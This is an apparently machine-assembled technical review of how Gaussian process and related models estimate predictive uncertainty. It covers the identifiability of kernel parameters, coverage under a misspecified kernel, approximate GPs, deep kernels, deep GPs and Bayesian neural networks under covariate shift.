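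The cross term is zero because, for Gaussian data, the error of the ideal prediction $\mu_\theta$ is independent of the training outputs, and the gap between the two predictions depends only on those outputs. Zimmerman and Cressie proved this in 1992, as Rivera recounts in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*. The plug-in variance estimates the first term and omits the second, so its intervals tend to be too narrow.

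Plug-in intervals, which treat the fitted kernel parameters as known, usually omit only a little uncertainty among the training points. In Rivera's simulations with the correct kernel family, nominal 95% plug-in intervals covered 91–92% of true function values with 36 measurements on a regular grid, and 94–95% with 100.

If the kernel is stationary and the prior mean is known, the omitted term vanishes far from the data because both predictions return to that mean. The variance there is the signal variance, and coverage depends on how well the modeller has estimated it.

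### What dense data cannot determine

The Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter $\nu$ in addition to the signal variance and length-scale. With $\nu = 1/2$ the kernel is the exponential one, whose functions are very rough, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches the squared exponential. Kaufman and Shaby (2011), in *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics*, build on a theorem that Zhang proved in 2004 for Matérn kernels with known $\nu$ and up to three inputs. On a bounded region, two such priors are equivalent, meaning that no amount of data from the region can distinguish them with certainty, exactly when they share the ratio

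$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\ell^{2\nu}}.$$

As measurements fill the region, a modeller can estimate this ratio more and more precisely, but no estimator of the signal variance or the length-scale alone is guaranteed to converge to its true value. Stein calls quantities like this ratio microergodic in his 1999 book on spatial interpolation.

The exponential kernel shows what this means for extrapolation. With one exact measurement, the posterior variance at distance $d$ is

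$$v(d)=\sigma_f^2\big(1-e^{-2d/\ell}\big).$$

The pairs $(\sigma_f^2,\ell)=(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$ both have $\sigma_f^2/\ell=1$. At distance 0.1 their variances are 0.181 and 0.195, a difference few users would notice. At distance 1 the variances are 0.86 and 1.57, and far away they tend to 1 and 4, where the second model's intervals are twice as wide as the first's.

Adding more exact measurements before the last one would not change these numbers, because under the exponential kernel with one input, the prediction beyond the edge of the data depends only on the nearest exact measurement. Between measurements, the two models agree almost perfectly. For example, midway between two exact measurements 0.02 apart, both variances are 0.0100.

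The reason is that closely spaced data reveal mainly the function's small steps. The difference between its values at two points a short distance $h$ apart has variance

$$2\sigma_f^2\big(1-e^{-h/\ell}\big)\approx 2\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\ell}\,h,$$

which depends on the ratio. How far the function eventually strays from its mean becomes visible only over several length-scales. If (1, 1) is the true pair, infinitely many exact measurements on an interval of length 1 give it an average advantage over (4, 4) of only 0.46 in log likelihood, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. On an interval of length 20 the ratio is about 23. Kaufman and Shaby likewise stress that the data do contain information about each parameter, and that a length-scale much shorter than the region can be estimated well.

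Knowing the ratio is nearly enough to make predictions inside the region. Kaufman and Shaby show that a model with the wrong length-scale but the right ratio gives a variance that becomes correct as the data become denser. They also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several Matérn processes on a unit square. With 900 or more measurements and both parameters fitted, the mean squared error was within about 0.1% of the best possible, and coverage was close to nominal in nearly all cases. Fixing the length-scale at a fifth of its true value could raise the error almost sixfold, so the theorem doesn't justify choosing it arbitrarily. All their prediction points lay inside the square, and these results don't carry over to points outside it.

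Whether the theorem applies depends on the number of inputs and the kernel family. *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes* (2020) notes that with five or more inputs, dense data in principle determine both Matérn parameters. *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in $\mathbb{R}^4$* (2026) concludes that unlimited data also separate the models in the boundary case of four inputs. *Fixed-domain asymptotic properties of maximum composite likelihood estimators* (2022) cites a proof that all parameters are identifiable for a product of exponential kernels over two or more inputs.

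The public concrete dataset has eight inputs, so the theorem does not rule out learning its Matérn parameters. But 1,030 rows are far from dense in eight dimensions, and flat ridges can occur with any finite dataset.

### Coverage when the true function is rougher than the kernel assumes

Intervals inside the source region can also be wrong, even with dense data, if the kernel assumes too much smoothness. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, prove this for a close approximation to the squared exponential kernel.

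The setting is an idealised form of regression. The data are the function's coefficients in a series such as a Fourier series, each observed with independent noise of variance $1/n$. The prior gives the $i$-th coefficient a variance of $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, where $a$ is chosen using the marginal likelihood and a larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter length-scale. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. It covers the truth if the entire true function lies inside the ball.

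Coverage tends to zero as $n$ grows for every function whose squared coefficients stay between two constant multiples of $i^{-1-2\beta}$ for some $\beta>0$. These functions have detail at every scale, with a strength that falls off as a power of the frequency. Coverage still tends to zero if the ball is enlarged by any factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

The prior variances fall exponentially, much faster than the function's squared coefficients. Maximizing the marginal likelihood gives too long a length-scale for such a function, so the posterior leaves out the remaining fine detail. The credible ball shrinks as data accumulate, but the missing detail shrinks more slowly. For functions whose coefficients fall exponentially, the ball covers the true function if it is enlarged by a constant.

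Hadji and Szabó found the same problem in ordinary regression with noisy measurements at random inputs between 0 and 1. They ran each experiment 100 times. At the function's peak, near 0.32, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 1% of runs with 100 measurements and in none with 1,000. With the larger sample, coverage fell from 84% to 57% at 0.25 and from 98% to 97% at 0.75. If the target distribution were concentrated around the peak, the intervals would therefore almost never contain the true value, even though the source has plenty of data there.

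They tested two remedies. The first was to multiply the estimate of $a$ by $\log n$, which shortens the length-scale. This roughly doubled the width of the intervals and restored coverage at 0.25 and 0.75, but coverage at the peak reached only 35–55%. The second was to multiply the width by a factor of order $\log n$. This gave coverage of at least 96% everywhere, but made the intervals about seven times as wide with 1,000 measurements.

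A positive result exists for priors whose variances fall polynomially, as they do for Brownian motion and for the Matérn kernels. Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015), in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, consider regression at fixed inputs and estimate one overall scale factor for the prior, either from the data or by giving it a prior of its own. For Brownian motion, changing this factor is equivalent to changing the length-scale. They require the function's coefficients $f_j$ to satisfy a "polished tail" condition, which for polynomial decay is

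$$\sum_{j\ge m} f_j^2 \;\le\; L\sum_{j=m}^{\rho m} f_j^2$$

for some constants $L$ and $\rho$ and all sufficiently large $m$. The total strength of all detail finer than some scale must be at most $L$ times its strength in the next band of frequencies. The condition excludes, for instance, functions that look smooth over ever longer stretches of frequencies and then have a strong ripple that the noise still hides. Prior draws satisfy a stronger version of it with probability one.

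Under this condition, coverage tends to 100% if the modeller enlarges the credible sets by a large enough constant $M$. Separate intervals at the training inputs then cover the function at any chosen share of those inputs below 100%, provided that the posterior variance is not far below average at nearly all of them. Hadji and Szabó prove a similar result for their prior under a polished-tail condition, but the enlargement must then grow like $\log n$.

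These theorems are a reason to prefer a Matérn kernel to the squared exponential when the true smoothness is in doubt. They do not guarantee the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals, because $M$ has no stated value. The coverage they describe is also at the training inputs. The condition lets a modeller extrapolate from coarse detail to fine detail, but not from one region of inputs to another.

### Correcting the variance for a wrong kernel

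Rivera splits the prediction error differently, to separate the effect of a wrong kernel. The GP predicts a weighted sum of the measurements. If $w_\theta$ are the weights under the assumed kernel, $w_0$ the weights under the true one, and $\Sigma_0$ the true covariance matrix of the measurements, then the expected squared error is

$$v_0(x_*) + (w_\theta-w_0)^\top\Sigma_0(w_\theta-w_0).$$

The expected squared prediction error is the posterior variance under the true kernel with known parameters, plus a nonnegative error from using the wrong weights. If the kernel family is right, this second part comes only from estimating the parameters and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the kernel has the wrong smoothness, the second part settles at a positive constant, so correcting only for parameter uncertainty becomes useless as data accumulate.

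Rivera's corrected estimator multiplies the plug-in variance by a factor that comes from cross-validation:

1. Split the data at random into five parts, predict each part from a GP fitted to the other four, and repeat this for 20 random splits.
2. At each training input, average the squared held-out errors and subtract the noise variance, which a separate method estimates from pairs of nearby measurements.
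3. Divide the result by the average variance that the held-out GPs reported there. A ratio above 1 means that the model is overconfident.
4. Limit each ratio to between 0.5 and 4, and average the logarithms of the ratios around the new input, with more weight on closer training inputs.
5. Multiply the plug-in variance at the new input by the resulting factor. If the held-out errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, replace 1.96 by a larger value from Student's t distribution.

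The simulation always fits a squared exponential kernel, while the true kernel is either the same or one of three increasingly rough Matérn kernels. The true signal variance is 5.5, the length-scale 0.3 and the noise variance 0.55. Each of 1,000 repetitions has three prediction points and 36, 49 or 100 measurements in a unit square, with the measurements placed on a grid or in an irregular but evenly spread design. The table shows coverage of the true function near the centre of the square for 100 measurements on a grid. The average interval length is in parentheses. The bootstrap method simulates new datasets from the fitted model to account for uncertainty in the parameters.

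| True kernel | Plug-in | Bootstrap | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 94% (0.98) | 96% (1.08) | 99% (1.67) |
| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | 88% (1.27) | 89% (1.39) | 96% (1.88) |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | 82% (1.48) | 85% (1.61) | 94% (2.14) |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ | 63% (2.11) | 69% (2.43) | 86% (3.65) |

Assuming the wrong smoothness lowers the coverage of the plug-in intervals by up to 31 percentage points here. Accounting for parameter uncertainty recovers at most six of those points, and Rivera's correction recovers 23. More data do not help the plug-in method when the true kernel is the roughest. Its coverage at this point was 62% with 36 measurements and 63% with 100.

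When the kernel is right, the corrected intervals are 70% longer than the plug-in intervals and cover too much. With the roughest kernel, their coverage stays below nominal in every configuration, at 80–92%. Rivera attributes this to cross-validation, where the misspecification shows up only in weakened form. The limit of 4 on the ratios is another obstacle, because the true squared error at the centre of the square is about 4.3 times the model's reported variance, and an average of ratios no larger than 4 cannot reach that.

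Every prediction point lies inside the square, so the study does not test extrapolation. Far from the data, the correction would reuse the ratios of the nearest training inputs. Those ratios reflect short-range errors, but the interval width there depends on the signal variance. If the assumed kernel is too smooth but its signal variance is right, the distant intervals are already correct and the factor would make them too wide. If the signal variance is far too small, the factor can at most double the width, apart from the adjustment for heavy tails.

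### Averaging over the parameters

Instead of plugging in one estimate, a modeller can give the parameters a prior of their own and average the predictions over their posterior. In practice this means drawing $M$ sets of parameters from the posterior and computing a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $v_j$ with each. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the combined variance at an input is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2.$$

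The second term measures how much the predictions disagree, which the plug-in method ignores. *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021) also notes that this treatment increases the model's uncertainty. The combined distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, so Lalchand and Rasmussen take the ends of the 95% interval from simulated draws rather than from the variance.

They compared plug-in estimates with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the parameters' posterior, and with two faster approximations to that posterior. Two of their four datasets are time series that require extrapolation. On atmospheric CO₂, they trained on the first 545 of 732 observations and predicted the rest. Sampling reduced the root-mean-square error from 4.23 to 2.37, and its intervals contained the later observations, while the plug-in intervals were too narrow. On airline passenger numbers, they trained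 on 100 of 144 observations, and sampling reduced the error from 21.1 to 16.5. The gain was smaller on a random split of the concrete data, from 6.12 to 5.47, and there was none on a nearly linear wine dataset.

This is encouraging for extrapolation, but the evidence comes from two series, and the intervals were judged from plots without measuring how often they contain the true values. Sampling is the most exact method, but on the CO₂ series both fast approximations had a better average log predictive density, a score that rewards accurate predictions with suitable widths.

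Averaging over the kernel parameters does not add information missing from the data. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) explains that no estimator can recover the signal variance and length-scale separately from dense data in a bounded region, so their joint posterior cannot be expected to concentrate on the true values either. The prior remains influential along the direction in which the likelihood is flat.

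The two exponential models from before show how much this matters. If (1, 1) and (4, 4) have equal posterior weight, the combined 95% interval far from the data is ±3.3. If (4, 4) is true, that interval covers 90% of outcomes, while the interval from plugging in (1, 1) covers 67%. If the prior favours (1, 1) enough to make the posterior weights 90% and 10%, the combined interval is only ±2.2 and its coverage under (4, 4) falls to 73%. Lalchand and Rasmussen met this problem with the airline data, and centred a tighter prior on the plug-in estimates because several parameters were so weakly determined.

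Averaging over kernels from one family also keeps that family's assumptions. If every candidate is a squared exponential kernel, no weighted average of them will produce a rough function or a lasting trend.

### Comparing kernels at the target inputs

The most informative check is to refit the model with several kernels and compare their predictions at the inputs where it will be used. A sensible set contains the squared exponential, Matérn kernels with $\nu$ of 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2, and, if the target inputs lie beyond the data, a kernel with a linear trend. Pion and Vazquez cite a comparison by Petit and colleagues in which the kernel family often mattered more than the criterion used to fit its parameters.

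If the kernels fit the source data about equally well but give very different intervals on the target, the source data do not determine which intervals are right. Choosing the kernel with the best source score is then risky. Lawal and colleagues found that choosing a kernel on source data can change coverage under the hardest shift by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. Knowledge of the material or machine may rule out some kernels. If several remain, the modeller can report the range that their intervals span.

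For a stationary kernel, the fitted signal variance is worth checking separately because it sets the width of the predictive interval far from the training data. In the training data of Baten and colleagues, concrete strengths reach 16 ksi. With a constant mean of 6 ksi, a fitted signal standard deviation of 1 ksi would imply that almost all unfamiliar concrete has a strength between 4 and 8 ksi, which the training data already contradict. A standard deviation of 3 or 4 ksi is easier to defend.

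To find flat directions, fix the length-scale at a series of values, for example from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, and refit the other parameters each time. For measurements without noise and a prior mean of zero, Kaufman and Shaby give the best signal variance for each length-scale directly as

$$\hat\sigma_f^2(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{y}^\top R_\ell^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

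where $R_\ell$ is the correlation matrix of the training inputs. With noise, the optimiser has to do this step. A common rule of thumb treats all values within about 2 units of the maximum log likelihood as compatible with the data. The theory behind that rule is doubtful for parameters that dense data cannot determine, but it is a reasonable way to select alternatives.

The modeller should then compute the target intervals at both ends of the compatible range. In the line example, length-scales of 4 and 8 differ by only 0.26 in log likelihood, but they give intervals of ±7.8 and ±15.7 far from the data. Restarting the optimiser from several points is also worthwhile, since two runs that reach the same likelihood with different signal variances reveal the same problem.

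## Checking approximate, deep and neural versions of the model

Comparing intervals from several kernels is informative only if the software computes each posterior accurately. For large datasets, the software usually approximates the posterior, because the exact formulas use a matrix with one entry for every pair of training inputs. Doubling the number of training inputs multiplies the memory by four and the computing time by about eight. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) estimate that this matrix would need 550 GB of memory for a cancer dataset with 262,144 training images, while their graphics processor had 80 GB.

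### Inducing points

An inducing-point method summarises the data by the function's values at $m$ chosen inputs, the inducing points, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The usual variational version fits a Gaussian distribution to these values by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, and moves the inducing points to wherever they raise the bound most. The computing time falls from order $n^3$ to order $nm^2$. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, give the resulting variance as

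$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_{m*}^\top K_{mm}^{-1}(K_{mm}-S)K_{mm}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{m*},$$

where $\mathbf{k}_{m*}$ holds the kernel values between the new input and the inducing points, $K_{mm}$ the kernel values among the inducing points, and $S$ is the fitted covariance of the function values there. With a stationary kernel, $\mathbf{k}_{m*}$ is close to zero far from all the inducing points, so the variance returns to the signal variance, as it does in an exact GP.

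Nearer the data, the approximation can put the narrow part of the interval in the wrong place. The earlier example has one measurement at the origin, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With the only inducing point fixed half a length-scale from the measurement, the variational fit gives a standard deviation of 0.11 at the inducing point, where the exact value is 0.48, and 0.48 at the measurement, where the exact value is 0.10. Two length-scales from the measurement, on the side of the inducing point, the variational value of 0.95 is close to the exact value of 0.99.

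If the inducing point could move, training would place it on the measurement, where this approximation is exact. With thousands of measurements and a few hundred inducing points, some regions have to share one. Van der Lende and colleagues warn that a model with too few inducing points may behave as if it were underfitting.

### Random features and variance starvation

A random-feature method approximates the kernel itself. It represents the function as a weighted sum of a fixed number of cosine waves, with random frequencies chosen so that the sum has nearly the desired stationary kernel. The only unknowns are the weights, which have independent standard normal priors. If $\phi(x)$ lists the values of the waves at $x$ and $\Phi$ has one such row for each measurement, the posterior variance is

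$$v(x_*) = \sigma_n^2\,\phi(x_*)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\phi(x_*).$$

Every measurement adds to $\Phi^\top\Phi$, so enough measurements, even from a single region, determine all the weights. The variance then approaches zero everywhere, including where there are no data. In an exact GP with a squared exponential kernel, by contrast, even a very large dataset hardly reduces the variance several length-scales away from the data.

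*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls this underestimation of uncertainty away from the data variance starvation. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues show it in a model with 2,000 features, whose predictions away from the data are good with 4 observations and visibly worse with 1,000. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues trained a random-feature model on data with a gap in the middle. The interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as the interval on the data. Their inducing-point model gave similar intervals in the gap for both sample sizes.

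Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues propose using random features only for the prior. They draw a function $f$ from the random-feature prior and separately draw values $\mathbf{u}$ at the inducing points from their fitted distribution. The function

$$f(x) + \mathbf{k}_m(x)^\top K_{mm}^{-1}\big(\mathbf{u}-f(Z)\big)$$

is then approximately a draw from the posterior, where $Z$ is the set of inducing points and $\mathbf{k}_m(x)$ holds their kernel values with $x$. The second term corrects the draw near the data. Far away it vanishes and leaves a draw from the prior, so the spread of many such draws has the right width there.

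A modeller can also detect starvation without fitting an exact GP. The limit on how much data can reduce the variance of a stationary GP gives

$$v(x_*) \ge \sigma_f^2 - \frac{|\mathbf{k}_*|^2}{\sigma_n^2},$$

which takes only one kernel evaluation per training point. If an approximation reports a clearly smaller variance at a target input, it is wrong. The check detects nothing close to the data, where the right-hand side is usually negative.

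### Deep kernels and feature collapse

Distances between raw inputs mean little for images and other high-dimensional data. Deep kernel learning therefore passes each input through a neural network $g$ and applies an ordinary kernel to the resulting features, giving $k(g(x),g(x'))$. The modeller usually fits the network weights and kernel parameters together by maximising the marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it.

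When a GP is applied to a neural network's features, its variance grows with distance between features. Feature collapse occurs when the network maps an unfamiliar input close to the features of a training input. The GP then reports almost as little uncertainty as it would for the training input itself. The marginal likelihood is computed only at the training inputs, so it does not require other inputs to have distinctive features.

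*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows a deep kernel overfitting 200 points with one input. A squared exponential kernel fitted the same points smoothly. The deep kernel produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and it gave every pair of inputs a prior correlation close to 1. A plain neural network with the same architecture overfitted less.

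They explain this with the two terms of the marginal likelihood. At the best signal variance, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ for every kernel, so only the complexity penalty, $\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I|$, differs between kernels. A flexible network can reduce this penalty by making all the training points highly correlated.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the data still influence the penalty. If $\hat K_\theta$ is the kernel matrix and $\hat\sigma_n^2$ the noise variance, both divided by the signal variance, the penalty at the optimum is

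$$\frac n2\log\left(\frac1n\,\mathbf{y}^\top(\hat K_\theta+\hat\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}\right) + \frac12\log|\hat K_\theta+\hat\sigma_n^2I|.$$

The first term is large when the assumed correlations do not fit the outputs, which is why an ordinary squared exponential kernel does not always end up with a very large length-scale. The objection is correct, but a deep kernel, unlike an ordinary one, can rearrange the inputs so that high correlations fit the training outputs, which makes both terms small.

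The experimental results of Ober and colleagues also don't depend on the explanation. In one experiment, they predicted age from 23,708 photographs of faces, starting from a pretrained network. Raising the number of images per training step from 100 to 200 improved the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43 per image and reduced the test error from 0.38 to 0.34 in normalised units. Yet the average log likelihood of the test outcomes fell from −4.7 to −10.4, which suggests that the predicted variances were too small. These figures are averages over only three runs, but they are a reason to be wary of selecting a deep kernel by its marginal likelihood.

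### Preserving distances between inputs

Two remedies constrain the network so that distant inputs keep distant features. They are the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced, and deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues. Both aim for a network that satisfies

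$$L_1|x-x'| \le |g(x)-g(x')| \le L_2|x-x'|$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

Both methods use residual layers, which add a correction $h(x)$ to their input $x$, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch distances. If $h$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, the whole layer scales them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The lower limit weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. In their image experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalisation limit to 3 to preserve accuracy. For values above 1, this argument gives no lower limit. They acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to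 be correct, and that the network's downsampling steps violate the constraint.

DUE uses inducing points in its final layer, while SNGP uses random features. Random features can cause variance starvation, which can make SNGP's intervals too narrow even if its network preserves distances perfectly.

To test DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and checked whether they were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. Each model's score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. One existing deep kernel method scored 0.50, no better than chance, with an unconstrained network and 0.96 with a constrained one. The constrained version also used a different architecture, which scored 0.93 without any GP, so the architecture may account for part of the gain.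 DUE scored 0.96, SNGP 0.94 and an ensemble of five networks 0.97.

These scores depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so dividing every standard deviation in a regression model by ten would not change such a score. The same limitation applies to DUE's regression test under covariate shift, which predicts how individual children respond to a treatment. When DUE referred the half of the cases it was least certain about to an expert, the error on the rest was 1.05, against 1.63 when it referred cases at random. Its variance therefore identified difficult cases, but the test does not measure the coverage of its intervals.

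Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested SNGP and similar single-network methods on increasingly corrupted images and on simulated driving scenes. They found that many of the methods were poorly calibrated under shift, and that some of the regularisation techniques were only weakly related to calibration. They use "calibration" to mean how closely uncertainty tracks a model's errors, which is a looser requirement than correct coverage. A more favourable review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), reports that SNGP matches the calibration of an ensemble with close to the computation of one network, but this does not establish how SNGP behaves under a particular shift. Feature collapse also remains a concern, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still constrains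 its deep kernels to avoid it.

### Deep Gaussian processes on protein and seizure data

A deep GP feeds the output of one GP into another. This allows more varied functions than a single stationary kernel does, but it changes what happens far from the data. Suppose there are two layers with one GP each, and the first has a constant mean and a stationary kernel. Far from the data, the first layer's output $h$ returns to its prior distribution. If the second layer has mean $\mu_2$ and variance $v_2$, the variance of the final function is

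$$E[v_2(h)] + \mathrm{Var}[\mu_2(h)].$$

If the training inputs produced values of $h$ across this whole range, $v_2$ is small and the second term dominates. The interval then reflects how much the fitted function varies over that range, and it can be much narrower than the second layer's signal variance implies.

The posterior of a deep GP has no closed form, so the standard method approximates it by fitting inducing points in every layer and passing random samples through the layers. A deep sigma point process replaces the random samples with a small set of learned points and trains directly on the probability of the observed outcomes. Van der Lende and colleagues compared both models with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained neural networks.

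Their regression data, known as CASP, contain 45,730 protein structures with nine features and an outcome between 0 and 21 ångströms. Their classification task is to recognise seizures in 11,500 one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 features. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The regression calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated and observed coverage over a range of levels.

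| Model | CASP: mean absolute error (Å) | CASP: calibration error | Seizures: accuracy | Seizures: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 3.43 | 0.132 | 91.2% | 0.054 |
| Deep sigma point process | 4.02 | 0.026 | 96.9% | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.53 | 0.112 | 97.6% | 0.040 |

They then altered the test inputs in five ways, at severities $s$ from 0 to 0.8, without retraining. All features had been standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

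| Shift | Change to the inputs | Effect at $s=0.8$ on the protein data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation proportional to $s$ | Every feature becomes less informative |
| Masking | Sets each value to 0 with probability $s$ | About seven of nine features take their average value |
| Scaling | Multiplies every value by $1+s$ | A value of 2 becomes 3.6 |
| Permutation | Swaps in another row's value with probability $s$ | Each feature keeps its distribution, but combinations break up |
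| Outliers | Adds or subtracts three standard deviations with probability $s$ | About seven of nine features move far from their original value |

Van der Lende and colleagues pooled the five shifts in their plots, so they don't report error or calibration for each shift separately. On the protein data, the deep GP had the highest calibration error, and it rose most with severity. The deep sigma point process had the lowest at most severities, although it also rose, while the ensemble's stayed near 0.11. The deep GP began with the smallest prediction error, but this grew fastest and exceeded that of the deep sigma point process at high severities. The ensemble's prediction error was stable but the largest throughout.

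On the seizure data, calibration errors stayed low for all three models. The ensemble remained the most accurate. The sigma point model lost accuracy more sharply, and its calibration varied more under strong shifts.

The paper describes the ensemble as more robust in its abstract but favours the sigma point model in its conclusion. On the protein data, the ensemble's stability is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that makes little use of its inputs will also change little when they are corrupted. If outcomes were spread evenly between 0 and 21, always predicting 10.5 would give an error of 5.25, slightly better than the ensemble's 5.53.

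A single regression dataset is enough to show that deep GPs do not always stay calibrated under shift, but not to establish which model is generally the most robust. The five training runs per model used different random seeds on the same data, so their spread measures the randomness of training, not how the ranking would change on another problem. Pooling the shifts hides whether a model failed when inputs moved outwards, as in scaling, or towards the average, as in masking. Corrupting an input while keeping its old outcome may also change $p(y\mid x)$, in which case the shift is not purely a covariate shift.

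### Sampled and variational posteriors on tissue images

Zheng and colleagues asked whether sampling a GP's posterior gives better calibration than the variational approximation. The task was to detect metastatic breast cancer in small images of tissue. Because this is classification, the GP models a hidden function, and a sigmoid converts its value into the probability of a tumour.

The GPs took as input embeddings from Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images that converts each image into a list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues reduced each embedding to 512 numbers and did not train Phikon further, so the GP's training objective could not cause feature collapse. Phikon itself might still map different tissue to similar embeddings.

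To make sampling computationally feasible, they approximated the kernel matrix as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has only 200 columns, and sampled the 200 unknowns with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For predictions, they used the 200 training images that the factorisation selected as inducing points, so the uncertainty about the hidden function still returns to its prior level far from them. The procedure took about 22 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for a variational GP with 512 inducing points.

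Zheng and colleagues treat the test images in the first dataset, PCam, as coming from the training distribution. In CAMELYON17-WILDS, the 302,000 training images come from three hospitals and the 85,000 test images come from a fourth. The calibration error here is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Model | PCam: calibration error | New hospital: calibration error | New hospital: accuracy | New hospital: tumours missed |
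|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled GP | 0.049 | 0.021 | 97.3% | 3.1% |
| Variational GP | 0.087 | 0.173 | 84.8% | 30.4% |
| Small network on the same embeddings | 0.116 | 0.189 | 81.1% | 37.7% |
| U-Net on raw images | 0.059 | 0.092 | 81.7% | 21.7% |
| Vision transformer on raw images | 0.191 | 0.387 | 54.8% | 79.8% |

The sampled GP had a lower calibration error at the new hospital than on PCam, but this doesn't mean that the shift improved calibration. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two datasets differ, and they report no results for unused images from the three training hospitals. The study does support the ranking of the two GPs at the new hospital, which held on average over five runs of each, but the neural networks had only one run.

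Zheng and colleagues suggest that variational inference underestimates the posterior variance and so becomes overconfident. Underestimated variance cannot by itself explain the missed tumours. If the hidden function has a Gaussian distribution at some input, the predicted probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the mean is above zero, whatever the variance. Too little variance with the right mean would therefore make a variational GP's predictions overconfident without changing which images it classifies as tumours.

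The variational GP was also slightly more likely than the sampled GP to score a tumour image above a healthy one, with a probability of 0.994 against 0.992. Its scores for the new hospital therefore ordered the images well but were mostly too low. The two GPs also differed in their inducing points and kernel parameters, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

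### Bayesian neural networks that follow a poor prior

Sampling the posterior accurately can also make predictions worse. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over all its weights and averages its predictions over their posterior. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled this posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is much more accurate than the usual approximations. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, one such network was over five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, against 69% for the conventional network.

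Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight $w$ that connects it to the first layer is always multiplied by zero and does not affect the fit. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, say a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. If noise gives the pixel a value $c$ at test time, each network sampled from the posterior passes a random amount $wc$ to the first layer. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes $w$ to zero, so the resulting network ignores the pixel.

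The random amounts do not cancel when the model averages over many sampled networks, because each unit applies a nonlinear function. A common choice outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the unit receives nothing else, its average output is

$$E[\max(0,wc)] = \frac{\alpha|c|}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\alpha|c|,$$

which grows with the noise and changes the average prediction.

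The same happens whenever the training features satisfy a linear equation. If the ingredients of every concrete mix in the source added up to the same mass, the data would not determine the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias, but that combination would affect predictions for a target mix with a different total. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this combination keeps its prior distribution exactly if the first layer has independent Gaussian priors.

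In a GP, the same lack of information usefully increases the predictive variance. With a linear kernel and a zero-mean prior, an undetermined weight contributes nothing to the mean and adds $\alpha^2c^2$ to the variance, so the interval widens without moving. With a squared exponential kernel, moving the test point a distance $d$ away from the plane that contains the data multiplies its correlation with every training point by $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, so the mean returns towards the prior mean and the variance rises.

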